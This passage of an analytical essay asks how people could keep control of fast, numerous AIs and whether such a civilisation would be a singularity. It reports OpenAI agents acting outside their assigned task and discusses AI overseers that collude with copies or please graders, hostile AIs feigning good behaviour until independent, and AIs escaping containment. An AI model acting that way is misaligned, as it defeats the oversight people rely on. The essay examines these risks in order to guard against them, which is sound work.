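At a speed ratio of 50, an AI gets about half an hour of thought in 35 seconds. At a ratio of a million, it gets 13 months. Ratios are mostly below 10 on the complete tasks that researchers have measured so far, so a current model would usually get less than six minutes. But a job may involve many agents, and 10,000 of them would do about four days of combined work in the 35 seconds before they stopped.

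The 35 seconds cover only the last step of the loop. If somebody first took ten minutes to read a warning and decide what to do, an AI with a ratio of 50 would have the equivalent of nearly nine hours to think before the halt. A company can shorten this delay by letting an automatic system order the halt and leaving people to decide whether to restart. Chan and colleagues similarly recommend preparing for an intelligence explosion with measures that governments work out in advance and activate as evidence appears.

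A long pause also removes the speed advantage while people investigate. If a model has a ratio of 50, an eleven-day pause would deny it a year and a half of thought. But such a pause might be hard to order if stopping had become very expensive or if people had already chosen to hand over the decision.

Being able to halt AIs very quickly is of little use if nobody knows that a halt is needed, and it is already difficult to notice and understand what AIs are doing. OpenAI's roughly 1,200 agents, for example, acted together outside the task the company had set them, and Chan and colleagues report that recent systems are harder to oversee than earlier ones.

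### AIs that oversee other AIs

The obvious way to keep up with fast and numerous AIs is to have other AIs watch them. These overseers could read every message as fast as the watched AIs wrote it, and the overseers' owners could add more of them as the population grew. This would be the modern version of giving power to local governors, and it could supply the variety that Ashby's law requires.

An AI overseer that caught 95% of the 2,000 daily cases in the earlier example would miss 100 a day. A second overseer with the same success rate would reduce this to five if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. But if the second were a copy that missed the same cases, the two would still miss 100.

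False alarms would also be a problem. If the overseer wrongly flagged just 0.1% of the 20 million days of work, it would raise 20,000 false alarms a day along with 1,900 real ones, so only about 9% of the alarms would be real. If each alarm took two days to investigate, checking them all would require almost 44,000 investigators. In practice, people would have other AIs sort the alarms first, and would then depend on AI judgement to decide which problems they heard about.

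The plan therefore drops premises 1 and 2 and relies more on good motives. The overseers have to report honestly, even when the AI they are watching is a copy of themselves or offers them something they want, but they don't have to share every human goal. An overseer that has learned to please its grader may report whatever it expects people to reward. Chan and colleagues describe reliable oversight by AIs as an unsolved problem.

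Honest reporting is still less to ask for than good values in general, and developers can test for it by planting examples of misbehaviour and checking whether the overseer reports them. They can also use an older model they know better as the overseer, although it may miss what a newer one is doing. Tight rules would make an overseer easier to trust, but Chin and colleagues point out that such rules usually limit the available responses. An overseer that may only flag certain words is very predictable but easy to get around. Letting it investigate as it sees fit makes it more useful, but people then have to trust it more.

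Government ministers already rely on officials who know far more than they do about the details, and they control those officials through appointments, audits and rival sources of advice. The same methods could help people control AIs, as long as some of the advice is really independent and people can still replace an overseer that fails.

### Power, chips and human hands

In the 1998 discussion of Vinge's idea, one contributor argued that every singularity can be made finite "by a simple resistive term". In physics, an equation that predicts an infinite result usually leaves out something like friction. The contributor wrote that nothing works perfectly, that machines suffer breakdowns and power failures, and that any minority that got far ahead would still have to protect its physical necessities from "outraged humanity" and deal with everyone else to gain physical power.

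The mathematical point is correct. Suppose a quantity x starts at 1 and grows according to

dx/dt = x²

It becomes infinite at t = 1. Now add a resistive term:

dx/dt = x² − kx³

Growth stops when x reaches 1/k, so x never becomes infinite. But if k is 0.001, x still climbs to almost 1,000 soon after t = 1. Even with friction, then, people could face AIs about a thousand times more capable than the ones they started with.

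AIs run on chips that people make, in buildings that people repair, using electricity from power stations that people operate. While this lasts, people can refuse to supply what the AIs need. Hostile AIs would therefore have good reason to behave well until they could manage without people, which could take years because they would need their own factories and power stations.

But to use this power, people must know which machines to turn off. Chan and colleagues warn that more capable systems might spread beyond their owners' computers and form networks that are hard to contain. People must also be willing to accept the consequences. If hospitals and food suppliers relied on the same AIs, cutting the power could do more immediate harm than leaving it on. AIs could also pay or persuade some people to keep the machines running, so they could depend on human labour without needing humanity's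 approval.

A worldwide population of extremely fast AIs would struggle to act as one body. Sandberg points out that signals already travel close to the speed of light, so the faster an AI runs, the longer it has to wait, by its own standards, to hear from distant computers. A message between London and New York and its reply take at least about 60 milliseconds, which would feel like three seconds to an AI with a speed ratio of 50 and almost 17 hours at a ratio of a million. Sandberg suggests that parts of such a system might have reasons to break away. This would make a single coordinated takeover harder, but would leave people with many separate groups to correct.

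### Systems that people can understand

People could get through the loop faster if they understood the AIs better. In *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, Erden (2025) argues that the neural networks behind current models differ from nearly all other engineered systems because they have no clear division into parts. An engineer can usually take a machine apart, see what each part does and replace a faulty one. Most research tries to explain a network after training, but Erden would rather design AIs that people can understand from the start, at least one level at a time.

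Researchers can already detect some concepts, such as cheating, in a model's internal activity, so Erden goes too far in calling the inside of these systems totally incomprehensible. But repairing a model as a mechanic repairs an engine would require far more than detecting concepts. Designs that people can understand might also perform worse than today's networks, which would give developers a reason to avoid them.

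Understanding each AI would not be enough to understand a large group of them. The program that sold the E-Mini contracts followed a simple rule, yet regulators needed nearly five months to explain the Flash Crash. *A new sociology of humans and machines*, a review of research on groups that include both, concludes that nobody can work out what such a group will do from the behaviour of the people or the machines alone. Investigators would still need time to study how the AIs affected one another. Readable designs would help most after that, because once investigators had found the faulty part, they could change it in every copy without training a new model.

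## How competition and delegation could end human control

People could also lose control without any AI resisting them. They could hand decisions to AIs one at a time, each time for the sensible reason that rivals who had already done so were getting ahead. Vinge never described this route in full, but it starts from two arguments about competition that he made in 1993, one against banning superhuman machines and the other against relying on built-in safety rules.

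### Why a ban might fail

Vinge wrote that even if every government feared superhuman machines, the advantage of having them is so great that a ban "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

This argument assumes that the advantage is large enough to tempt somebody to break the ban, and that nobody can detect and stop them in time. It also assumes that whoever builds the machine gains the advantage. Vinge himself thought that people could not use a superhuman machine as their tool, and if he was right, building one first would not give its builder that advantage.

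An invented example shows how much this matters. Two countries are each deciding whether to build superhuman AI. Winning the race is worth 10 points and losing it costs 10. If both countries build, each has an even chance of winning. If the builder loses control of the machine, both countries lose 100 points instead. The table gives one country's average result:

| | 2% chance of losing control | 20% chance of losing control |
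|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 |
| Only this country builds | +7.8 | −12 |
| Only the rival builds | −11.8 | −28 |
| Both build | −2 | −20 |

At a 2% risk, each country does better by building, whatever the other does, so Vinge's argument works. At a 20% risk, each does better by matching its rival's choice to build or hold off, so a ban could last if each side could check on the other. With these payoffs, the incentive changes at a risk of one in eleven, or about 9%. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the risk of human extinction from misaligned AI within the decade above 10%, according to Business Today's *Machine vs. man*. But many people think the risk is far lower, and a government that agreed with them would have reason to race.

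History also only partly supports Vinge. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Few technologies offer a greater military advantage, so countries can hold back even when the temptation is strong. Restraint was easier because bomb material is hard to make and inspectors can look for the plants that make it. Biological weapons are easier to hide, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous programme to develop them after signing the 1972 convention that bans them.

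Training the largest AI models takes huge data centres full of specialised chips, which are hard to conceal. But a finished model is a set of files that a thief can copy, and better methods keep reducing the hardware needed for training. MacAskill estimates that the hardware needed for a fixed level of performance falls roughly threefold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 400 in five years, so inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites. A ban might therefore work for some years and then become much harder to enforce. Even a temporary ban would be useful if people spent the time learning to control AI.

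### Whether safe machines must lose to freer ones

Vinge's second argument was that safety rules would make a machine less able and so less competitive. He was replying to the engineer Eric Drexler, who thought people could restrict superhuman machines by rules or physical confinement and then examine their results safely.

Vinge still found the idea of a safe machine attractive. He imagined a willing servant with a thousand times its owner's abilities, which could grant every safe wish and have 99.9% of its time left over. Safety rules that halved the servant's abilities would matter to its owner only if a rival owned a servant without those rules.

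The argument holds only if safety reduces ability, customers care more about the lost ability than the added safety, and nobody imposes the same rules on every competitor. The first condition is only partly true of current models. A coding agent that cheats on its tests is both less safe and less useful, so its maker has a commercial reason to correct it. But waiting for human approval slows a model's work, and further testing delays its release. Competing developers are therefore likely to provide the kinds of safety that customers notice and pay for, but neglect the kinds that mainly protect everyone else.

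Strict rules can survive competition, as they have among airlines. An airline that skipped inspections could sell cheaper tickets, but regulators hold all airlines to the same standard, and crashes are too public for passengers to ignore. By contrast, an AI company whose products slowly weakened human control might never cause an accident that the public would notice.

In 2026, some leading companies accepted delays for the sake of safety. OpenAI said its September pause in training came "at a real competitive cost", as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. These are counterexamples to the strictest reading of Vinge, on which competition would allow no delay. But a few weeks is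 a small sacrifice, and OpenAI itself argues that cautious companies need protection. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes its argument that shared standards would allow progress without putting more careful developers at a disadvantage.

### What companies and governments agreed in 2026

The standards OpenAI wants would include a limit on how capable AI can become relative to people. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, proposed it on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The limit could rise as safety methods improved, and companies would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Constantin points out that they do not say where the first limit should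 be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

The agreements that companies have signed commit them to less. Under the voluntary White House accord of 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). In the Paris Call of 9 November, six countries and ten companies promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and neither the United States nor China signed it.

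Three days later, nonprofits including Public Citizen went much further and asked a court in San Francisco to stop five companies from developing more advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* reports that they sued under California's laws against unfair business practices. Vinge's first argument applies more directly to this suit than to either agreement, because if the suit succeeded, it would bind those five companies and leave their foreign competitors free to continue. How soon a competitor overtook them would depend on how far behind it was and whether it had relied on copying their work.

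The binding measure covers only a few companies and has not succeeded, while the measures with more signatories are voluntary and mild. Vinge would have predicted roughly this, though auditors could do some of the checking that a stricter agreement would need.

A limit on intelligence would also leave a large gap, even if every company respected it. Companies could still run any number of permitted AIs and delegate any number of decisions to them.

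### Gradual disempowerment

In his 1993 paper, Vinge repeated a dark joke of Drexler's, that governments with sufficiently powerful technology might "simply decide that they no longer need citizens". Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, develop a serious version of this idea. It requires no sudden jump in ability and no plot by AIs:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well at present, for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These institutions also depend on human work and thought, so they fail if they treat people too badly.
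2. AIs become better and cheaper than people at most work, including making decisions. Firms and governments that refuse to use them fall behind.
3. The institutions then need people less. This also weakens deliberate steering, because a strike achieves little if AIs can do the strikers' jobs, and people without wages have less money to spend.
4. Institutions drift towards other things that they already reward, such as profit or military strength, and AIs pursue these more effectively than people did.
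5. Drift in one institution spreads to others. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying against laws that would stop them.
6. Eventually people can no longer command resources or influence what happens.

Kulveit and colleagues support the third step, which is the important one, with the example of states that get most of their revenue from oil. These states depend less on taxing their citizens, so they have less reason to listen to them. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from people's wages and spending. If a tenth of the population stops working and buying in protest, the government loses about 8% of its revenue. If AI companies come to pay most of the taxes and the people's share falls to 10%, the same protest costs the government about 1%.

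Rulers, even dictators, also depend on police and soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their neighbours. Automated forces would remove that check, and better surveillance could stop many protests before they began.

There are counterexamples. Norway has been rich in oil for half a century and remains a democracy, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil. Retired people do little paid work in most countries, but politicians court them because they vote. So people can deliberately steer institutions for a time even when those institutions don't depend on them economically. The pensioners' case is less reassuring about AI, though, because younger workers have parents and expect to grow old themselves, whereas AIs have no prospect of becoming human.

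Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In an economy that produces 100 units, people might receive 60. If the economy grows to 10,000 units and their share falls to 1%, they receive 100. They are richer but have almost no say in what the economy does, which is relative disempowerment. Disempowerment becomes absolute if AI businesses can outbid people for land and energy, so that people struggle to afford necessities even as the economy grows.

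People might not see the loss of control coming. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues include in their paper, wages rise during the early stages of automation and collapse only shortly before it is complete. Voters who judged by their pay would have little reason to object until they had lost most of their bargaining power.

Their argument also assumes that AI keeps advancing while people lose influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, says that these scenarios share this assumption. It might be false, because if automation caused mass unemployment early on, voters could slow automation down while governments still depended on them. The danger is greatest if the change stays comfortable for a long time.

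### A ministry that has to keep up

A hypothetical ministry buys a country's grain and fuel on world markets. Each of its 40 officials spends two working days on an offer, so together they handle 100 offers a week. They check the price, the supplier, and whether the purchase would make the country too dependent on anyone.

At first, the ministry uses AIs to draft the assessments, and the officials still decide. Then neighbouring countries let their AIs accept offers within minutes. The best offers are gone before the officials finish reading, and bread becomes more expensive than across the border. So the minister lets the AIs accept small contracts without asking.

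Sellers now deal mostly with machines, so they break their supplies into smaller offers that stay open for only a few minutes each. The ministry soon faces 10,000 offers a week. Checking them all would leave the officials less than ten minutes for each. They review only the largest 1% themselves, which stay open longer, and study those for two days as before.

Nobody has made a foolish decision so far. The AIs have followed their instructions, and the officials still approve every large purchase. But the other 9,900 contracts, each too small for anyone to review, could together tie the country to a single supplier. Junior officials used to learn the trade on small contracts, which the AIs now handle. When the senior officials retire, their successors will never have bought anything themselves and will have to rely on the AIs' account of the large contracts too. The ministry has 40 trained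 officials and would need 4,000 to go back to the old method.

The pressure would be stronger in a defence ministry, where being late could mean losing a war. MacAskill imagines the twentieth century happening ten times faster, while people still think at their usual speed. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a 24-hour deadline would probably have led them to a much riskier course. A government in that position might well let an AI choose, especially if it believed its enemy was already doing so.

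### Whether slow institutions protect people

The ministry in this example changed quickly, which real ministries rarely do. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but at a pace limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by AI's abilities. Staff have to learn new ways of working, and managers have to decide whom to blame when something goes wrong. In an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI in this respect with electricity and the internet.

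This is a good reply to anyone who expects society to change as fast as the models do. However, it is reassuring about control only if it is true of every competitor. If every ministry in the region were equally slow, ours could keep taking two days per offer. But a new trading company has no old staff to retrain and could put AIs in charge from the start. The delay would protect people only if new companies faced it too, for example because courts or customers insisted on dealing with a person.

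People would also have to use the extra time. Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual process, so a slower pace doesn't refute their argument and could make each step easier to accept. Kapoor and colleagues don't treat slowness as enough either. They want serious institutional reform and regard society's resilience, its ability to withstand and recover from harm, as the most neglected defence.

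### Hanson on descendants

Robin Hanson offers a different reassurance, arguing that no generation has ever controlled its descendants, who have often lived by values their ancestors would have found shocking. If AIs are our descendants in the same sense, losing control of the future to them is less of a break with the past than it seems.

Hanson is right that people often judge AI against a kind of control over the future that they never had. But past generations usually lost control of what happened after they died. A woman of seventy may dislike how her grandchildren vote, but she can vote too, and they have reasons to look after her. If a new generation of AIs arrived every year, she could live through 25 generations of change in the 25 years that one human generation takes, and the outcome would affect her own income and safety.

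Hanson's argument can reassure people alive now only if AIs would leave them secure while taking over the future. AIs might do that if they relied on the same laws of property and contract as people did, because they would then have a reason to keep those laws intact. The argument can reassure people about the long run only if AIs would also inherit enough of what people value. Children get much of this from their genes and upbringing, while AIs get it from human writing and from training that developers don't yet fully understand. Ancestors could do little about the values of distant descendants, but today's developers have some influence over the values of AIs, so they can't excuse a bad result by pointing out that no generation ever had control.

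### The dispute of November 2026

A public argument began in late November over whether people should ever willingly give up control to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will hand authority to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should, once it is safe to do so. As with self-driving cars, the reasoning is that if an AI prevents disasters better than any person can, keeping a person in charge leads to more deaths. Mills connected this view with remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, including one from February that people would want to hand decisions to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

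Anthropic replied that Amodei has often argued for human control and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei called the suggestion that he wanted to surrender human free will "absurd". In his full statement, which NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reprints, he compared government by AI to autocracy. He wrote that people should not trade away legitimacy or self-determination for better decisions from either one. He had mixed views on letting AIs complete whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, and thought society might need limits on AIs that build other AIs. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* notes that he did not address his earlier remarks.

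Other leaders had already taken positions without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Altman said that a cure for cancer would be "a terrible sales pitch" if it meant losing all control over the future. Amodei accused some rival chief executives of repeating slogans about human control while selling products much like Anthropic's. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, agreed with Amodei on this point.

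Many people in the industry seem to expect a handover to AI whether or not they want one. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this the "silent consensus" and says insiders share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an unnamed developer at a large AI company who did not prefer rule by AI but saw no other option once superintelligence exists. The blogger thezvi, in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks every alternative proposed so far is worse or unstable, except not building superintelligence. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* objects that a truly democratic process would begin by asking whether to build it at all.

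In public, the company leaders agree more than their argument suggests. Amodei, Altman and Wang all reject government by AI, yet all three companies sell or develop AIs that do more and more work unsupervised. The difficulty for all of them is that AIs given enough tasks can end up governing. In the imaginary ministry, the minister only let AIs buy some grain, but they ended up setting trade policy without anyone having voted for it.

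### Control lost and control given away

People can delegate a task without losing control, just as a delivery company can control its parcels without steering the trucks. Chin and colleagues point out that control also belongs to particular people. For example, a minister might still be able to redirect the ministry's AIs long after the public had lost any influence over the minister.

Control that people have given to AIs is recoverable if they can take it back when they want to, with losses they can bear. To do this, they have to be able to tell that the results are bad, which is difficult if the AIs also write the reports. Someone else has to be able to do the work, and the AIs have to give up their authority when asked. The people who take control back also have to survive competition from those who don't.

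The ministry could meet the first three conditions with some effort. It could pay independent inspectors to count the grain, and it could have officials buy without AIs one week in ten to keep the skill. If the AIs were well behaved, they would hand over the contracts on request. The fourth condition is harder to meet, because if the ministry alone went back to two-day decisions, it would lose the best offers again.

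However, all the ministries could go back together by agreeing to buy only from sellers who kept every offer open for at least two days. This rule would remove the advantage of deciding in minutes, much as a trading pause does on a stock exchange, and buyers could still use AIs for advice. It would be much easier to enforce than a limit on intelligence, because every buyer could see how long an offer stayed open.

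## Whether it would be a singularity without an explosion

Suppose every company obeyed a limit on how intelligent an AI may be, but kept making the permitted AIs faster and running more of them. The result might be a civilisation of 50 million AIs, each about as able as a good human professional, that think 50 times as fast as people and pursue some aims that people reject. Neither humans nor AIs would ever build a better mind. A similar civilisation could arise without a limit if the returns to research effort stayed below 1, so that improvements in AI came ever more slowly.

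In this case, each AI's ability stays fixed, but nothing else has to. Their number can keep growing, their hardware can get faster, and they can make discoveries in medicine or physics as people do. The philosopher Max More considered a very similar case in 1998 and expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He thought a few superfast human-level minds would make little difference, and that millions working together would bring impressively swift improvements but no radical break with the past.

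### What Vinge treated as essential

Vinge called two different things the essence of the Singularity in his 1993 paper. When he compared his idea with von Neumann's, he wrote that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Later he imagined a world in which hardware progress stalls and no machine ever wakes up, and wrote that there would never be "the intellectual runaway which is the essence of the Singularity".

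The 50 million AIs may count as a singularity if its essence is superhumanity, because they have what Vinge called weak superhumanity, but not if its essence is the runaway. One of his sentences contrasts superhuman minds with ordinary technical progress, and the other contrasts a runaway with machines that never become minds. He wrote neither with this case in mind. He expected superhuman minds and a runaway to arrive together, so he didn't need to decide what to call one without the other.

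Vinge also wrote that copying and merging pieces of a mind, and letting a self grow or shrink to suit a problem, were essential features of both strong superhumanity and the singularity. AIs of fixed ability could be copies of one another, and perhaps they could merge. But a self that grew until it could solve harder problems would have gained ability, which this case rules out.

In September 1998, in the debate with Finney and colleagues, Vinge reduced his position to two claims: that superhuman intelligence is a plausible outcome if technical progress continues, and that its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He left out the runaway and did not say how fast the change would be. Hanson had argued in the same debate that timing was the essential difference between Vinge's view and what most people would accept. By his account, most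 people would grant that superhuman AIs might transform the world over a billion years, but Vinge expected them to do it within a few years.

Vinge treated his opinions about speed as forecasts. He divided the possible futures into no singularity, a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff. He wrote that if he had to bet, he would rank a very hard takeoff as most likely, followed by no singularity because people never learn to manage complex software.

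In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge said that a soft takeoff could be so gradual that people would disagree about when it began and ended, while a hard takeoff might be over within 100 hours and have no obvious precursors. He imagined a hard takeoff as a side effect of an innocent experiment, an inadvertent marketing coup or the climax of an arms race.

Vinge accepted that a singularity could be slow, through a soft takeoff, but a soft takeoff still ends with minds better than ours. The 50 million AIs are closer to his sped-up uploads, which have the same combination of human ability and extra speed. He thought those uploads would look superhuman only from outside.

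The case probably counts as a singularity by the 1998 version, if weak superhumanity is enough. People would understand the resulting progress less well than past advances, mainly because there would be so much of it.

### Rival definitions

Nick Bostrom pointed out in 1998 that writers used "the singularity" for at least three separate claims:

- Verticality: technological progress becomes extremely fast.
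- Superintelligence: minds far more capable than people come into existence.
- Unpredictability: people can know almost nothing about what follows.

Vinge seemed to believe all three claims, but Bostrom couldn't tell whether he would still call it a singularity if one of them turned out to be false. Bostrom also considered fast progress without superintelligence, in a world that had learned to manufacture almost anything atom by atom. He doubted that this would be a singularity, because designing complex machines would remain very hard, and Vinge agreed. But 50 million fast engineers would remove much of that difficulty.

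Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), sorted the field into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one. The table gives both:

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to the future | Progress follows smooth curves, so people can forecast when inventions will arrive |
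| Event horizon | Minds better than human ones will make the future different in kind | Nobody less intelligent can predict that future at all |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can make still smarter minds | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, up to physical limits |

Yudkowsky argued that the three schools' core claims support one another but their strong claims conflict. For example, someone who extends today's computing trends to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman AI, assumes that the new minds will neither make the future unpredictable nor speed up progress. The 50 million AIs fit the core claim about accelerating change. The other two schools require intelligence beyond the human level.

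Chalmers distinguished three senses of "singularity". The loose sense covers ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. The core sense is Good's intelligence explosion, with or without a rise in speed. In the strict sense, speed and intelligence become infinite. A civilisation of AIs in which no AI builds a better one would not be a singularity in the core sense, even if the AIs were very fast, because Chalmers did not count extra speed as extra intelligence. He did think a limited gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would produce at least some of an explosion's effects.

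In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers wrote that even greater-than-human intelligence "falls short of a full singularity". But his answer to Hanson in the same paper suggests a way for an AI civilisation to become far more capable without better minds. Hanson had argued that rising IQ scores and cultural development would eventually produce any level of intelligence. Chalmers replied that this would take too long. IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade, or only 90 points in 300 years. The growth in the intelligence of human communities may be as large as the difference between a mouse and a person, but it took about 100,000 years.

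Keeping each AI's ability fixed would not stop the aggregate intelligence of an AI civilisation from growing. At a speed ratio of 1,000, the civilisation would live through 100,000 years in a century. If its culture developed as ours did, the community could become enormously more capable in that time, even if each newly started AI was no cleverer than the first. At a ratio of 50, the same development would take 2,000 years. The real process would be slower in both cases, because experiments and other things a culture depends on would not all speed up as much.

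Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, lists nine meanings of the term, including a crisis caused by growing complexity and the moment when accelerating progress begins to slow. The one that best fits this case is a phase transition, a shift to a new form of organisation, such as AIs succeeding humanity.

A transition of this kind does not require acceleration. Sandberg describes a "linear takeover", in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises in a straight line and passes it. The same reasoning applies to the amount of thinking that AIs do. Suppose people do one unit of thinking work a year, and AIs add a quarter of a unit to their own total every year. After t years, people's share of the work is

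1 / (1 + 0.25t)

People's share of the thinking falls from all of it to a half after four years, a quarter after 12 and a tenth after 36. This happens even though the AIs' contribution grows by the same amount each year and no AI becomes more intelligent.

### Infinity and Hutter's puzzle

Hutter defines a singularity as infinite change in an observable quantity within a finite time. The 50 million AIs could not meet that definition, because they run on a finite number of chips with a finite speed. Hutter thinks physics probably rules out a singularity in this strict sense, but that turning the whole planet into computers would be a reasonable approximation.

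Whether a quantity becomes infinite can also depend on the scale used to measure it. Hutter imagines a chess program whose score, t, rises steadily from 0 towards 1, the score of perfect play. If the program's intelligence is measured as 1/(1 − t) instead of t, it becomes infinite as t reaches 1, although the program plays the same moves. Vinge never required a quantity to become infinite, only a point where some regularity breaks down.

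Hutter also imagines a society of software minds in a simulated world, where the minds and their surroundings are sped up equally. The inhabitants can't tell that anything has changed, because a day's work still takes a day by their own clocks. If they can see out, the people outside appear slower but no less intelligent. If the extra computing power is used to run more minds instead, each mind remains as limited as before. The society might invent things faster, but Hutter sees no clear link between the number of people who make a decision and how intelligent the decision is.

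The inhabitants would therefore experience no intelligence explosion, and outsiders would soon lose track of what was happening. Hutter asks whether an explosion has taken place if nobody experiences one. In this case, no intelligence explosion has occurred, because no mind has become more intelligent. But the increase in speed is real even if the inhabitants can't feel it, and outsiders would still have to deal with its effects.

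Real AIs would also notice the difference, because they would have to wait for people, experiments and deliveries. Hutter's puzzle arises only if a society and its whole world speed up together.

He adds that if human intelligence is already close to the highest possible level, outsiders could record a faster society and understand it in slow motion. They could do the same with human-level AIs even if greater intelligence is possible, though in either case they would have difficulty finding time to watch the recordings.

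### Jumps in economic growth

Robin Hanson treats a possible singularity as the next in a series of jumps in the growth rate of the world economy. Hutter reports his figures:

| Period | Time for the economy to double |
|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | 250,000 years |
| Farming | 900 years |
| Industry | 15 years |
| After superhuman intelligence | A month, or possibly a week |

Growth became about 280 times faster with farming and 60 times faster with industry. Another 60-fold jump would make the economy double every three months, and another 280-fold jump would make it double about every 20 days. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gives a figure of about two weeks for a jump similar in size to the previous two.

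Extra speed alone might not cause such a jump. Hanson argued in 1998 that faster calculation makes some kinds of production cheaper, which raises output once but doesn't make it grow faster afterwards. Copying minds could have a lasting effect on growth. A company that buys more and more machines eventually runs short of people to use them, but if the workers are also machines, it can buy those too. Sandberg likewise concludes that extremely rapid growth would become likely if people could copy minds.

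A simple model shows how rapid the growth might be. Suppose that all the equipment in an economy, including the AIs' chips, costs C times as much as the economy produces in a year, and that a share s of production goes into more equipment. If nothing wears out or runs short, the doubling time in years is

0.69 × C / s

If C is 3 and s is a half, the economy doubles about every four years, compared with every 15 today. To double every month with the same s, equipment would have to produce goods worth its own price about every three weeks. Faster thinking would help engineers design such equipment, but factories would still have to build it that quickly. AIs of fixed ability could therefore plausibly cause a new period of faster growth, but monthly doubling would require a revolution in manufacturing.

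### The case under each definition

Applied to the 50 million AIs, the definitions give these verdicts:

| Definition | Is it a singularity? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman minds (Vinge, 1993) | Only in the weak sense | The AIs are faster than people but no better in kind |
| An intellectual runaway (Vinge, 1993) | No | No AI builds a better one |
| Superhuman minds and less understandable progress (Vinge, 1998) | Probably | Speed makes the AIs superhuman to outsiders, who can't keep up with their work |
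| Verticality (Bostrom) | Partly | Software and mathematics could advance very fast, but experiments and construction would still take time |
| Superintelligence (Bostrom) | No | Each mind stays at a human level |
| Unpredictability (Bostrom) | No | People could still predict some outcomes and understand individual AIs |
| Accelerating change, core claim (Yudkowsky) | Yes | Technology can feed on itself without better minds |
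| Event horizon, core claim (Yudkowsky) | No | It requires minds that improve on human intelligence |
| Intelligence explosion (Yudkowsky; Chalmers, core sense) | No | The case rules it out |
| Ever faster change with unpredictable consequences (Chalmers, loose sense) | Probably, for a time | Change could keep accelerating while the AIs multiply and get faster |
| Infinite change in finite time (Hutter; Chalmers, strict sense) | No | Chips and energy are finite |
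| A jump in the growth rate (Hanson) | Possibly | Copying removes the shortage of workers, but production may remain slow |
| A new form of organisation (Sandberg) | Yes, if AIs come to run most institutions | This depends on who makes the decisions, not on how intelligent they are |

Definitions of a singularity that require better minds or infinite quantities most clearly exclude a civilisation of AIs without an intelligence explosion. Definitions based on what happens to society can include it, though sometimes only if the AIs are numerous enough or have enough authority.

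### What turns on the word

Hanson lost patience with the word "singularity" in the 1998 debate. He had tried to focus the discussion on Vinge's concept because many people expected big, fast changes but few agreed on what they would be or why they would happen. After reading Vinge's restatement, he concluded that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Vinge also had dramatic opinions about timing, but they were not part of his concept and he would not defend them.

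Hanson's complaint is fair, because a prediction that almost any large change would confirm has very little content. In 2007, Yudkowsky made the related demand that a view of the singularity have premises and a conclusion as well as a definition.

The argument that people could lose control rests on premises about the AIs' speed, numbers, aims and access to things that matter. None of these premises requires an AI to become more intelligent. If 50 million AIs took over a country's decisions and refused to give them back, the loss would matter just as much to its citizens even without a singularity. Chalmers similarly observed that people care about the singularity because they care about particular abilities, such as making weapons or taking over the world.

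The choice of definition can still do harm if people write it into a rule. Suppose a law gave a government emergency powers over AI companies as soon as any model passed a certain level of intelligence. In the case considered here, no model would ever pass that level, so the government could never use those powers, however many decisions people handed over to AIs. A law could instead limit how many copies a company may run, or which decisions AIs may make without human involvement.

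### What does depend on an explosion

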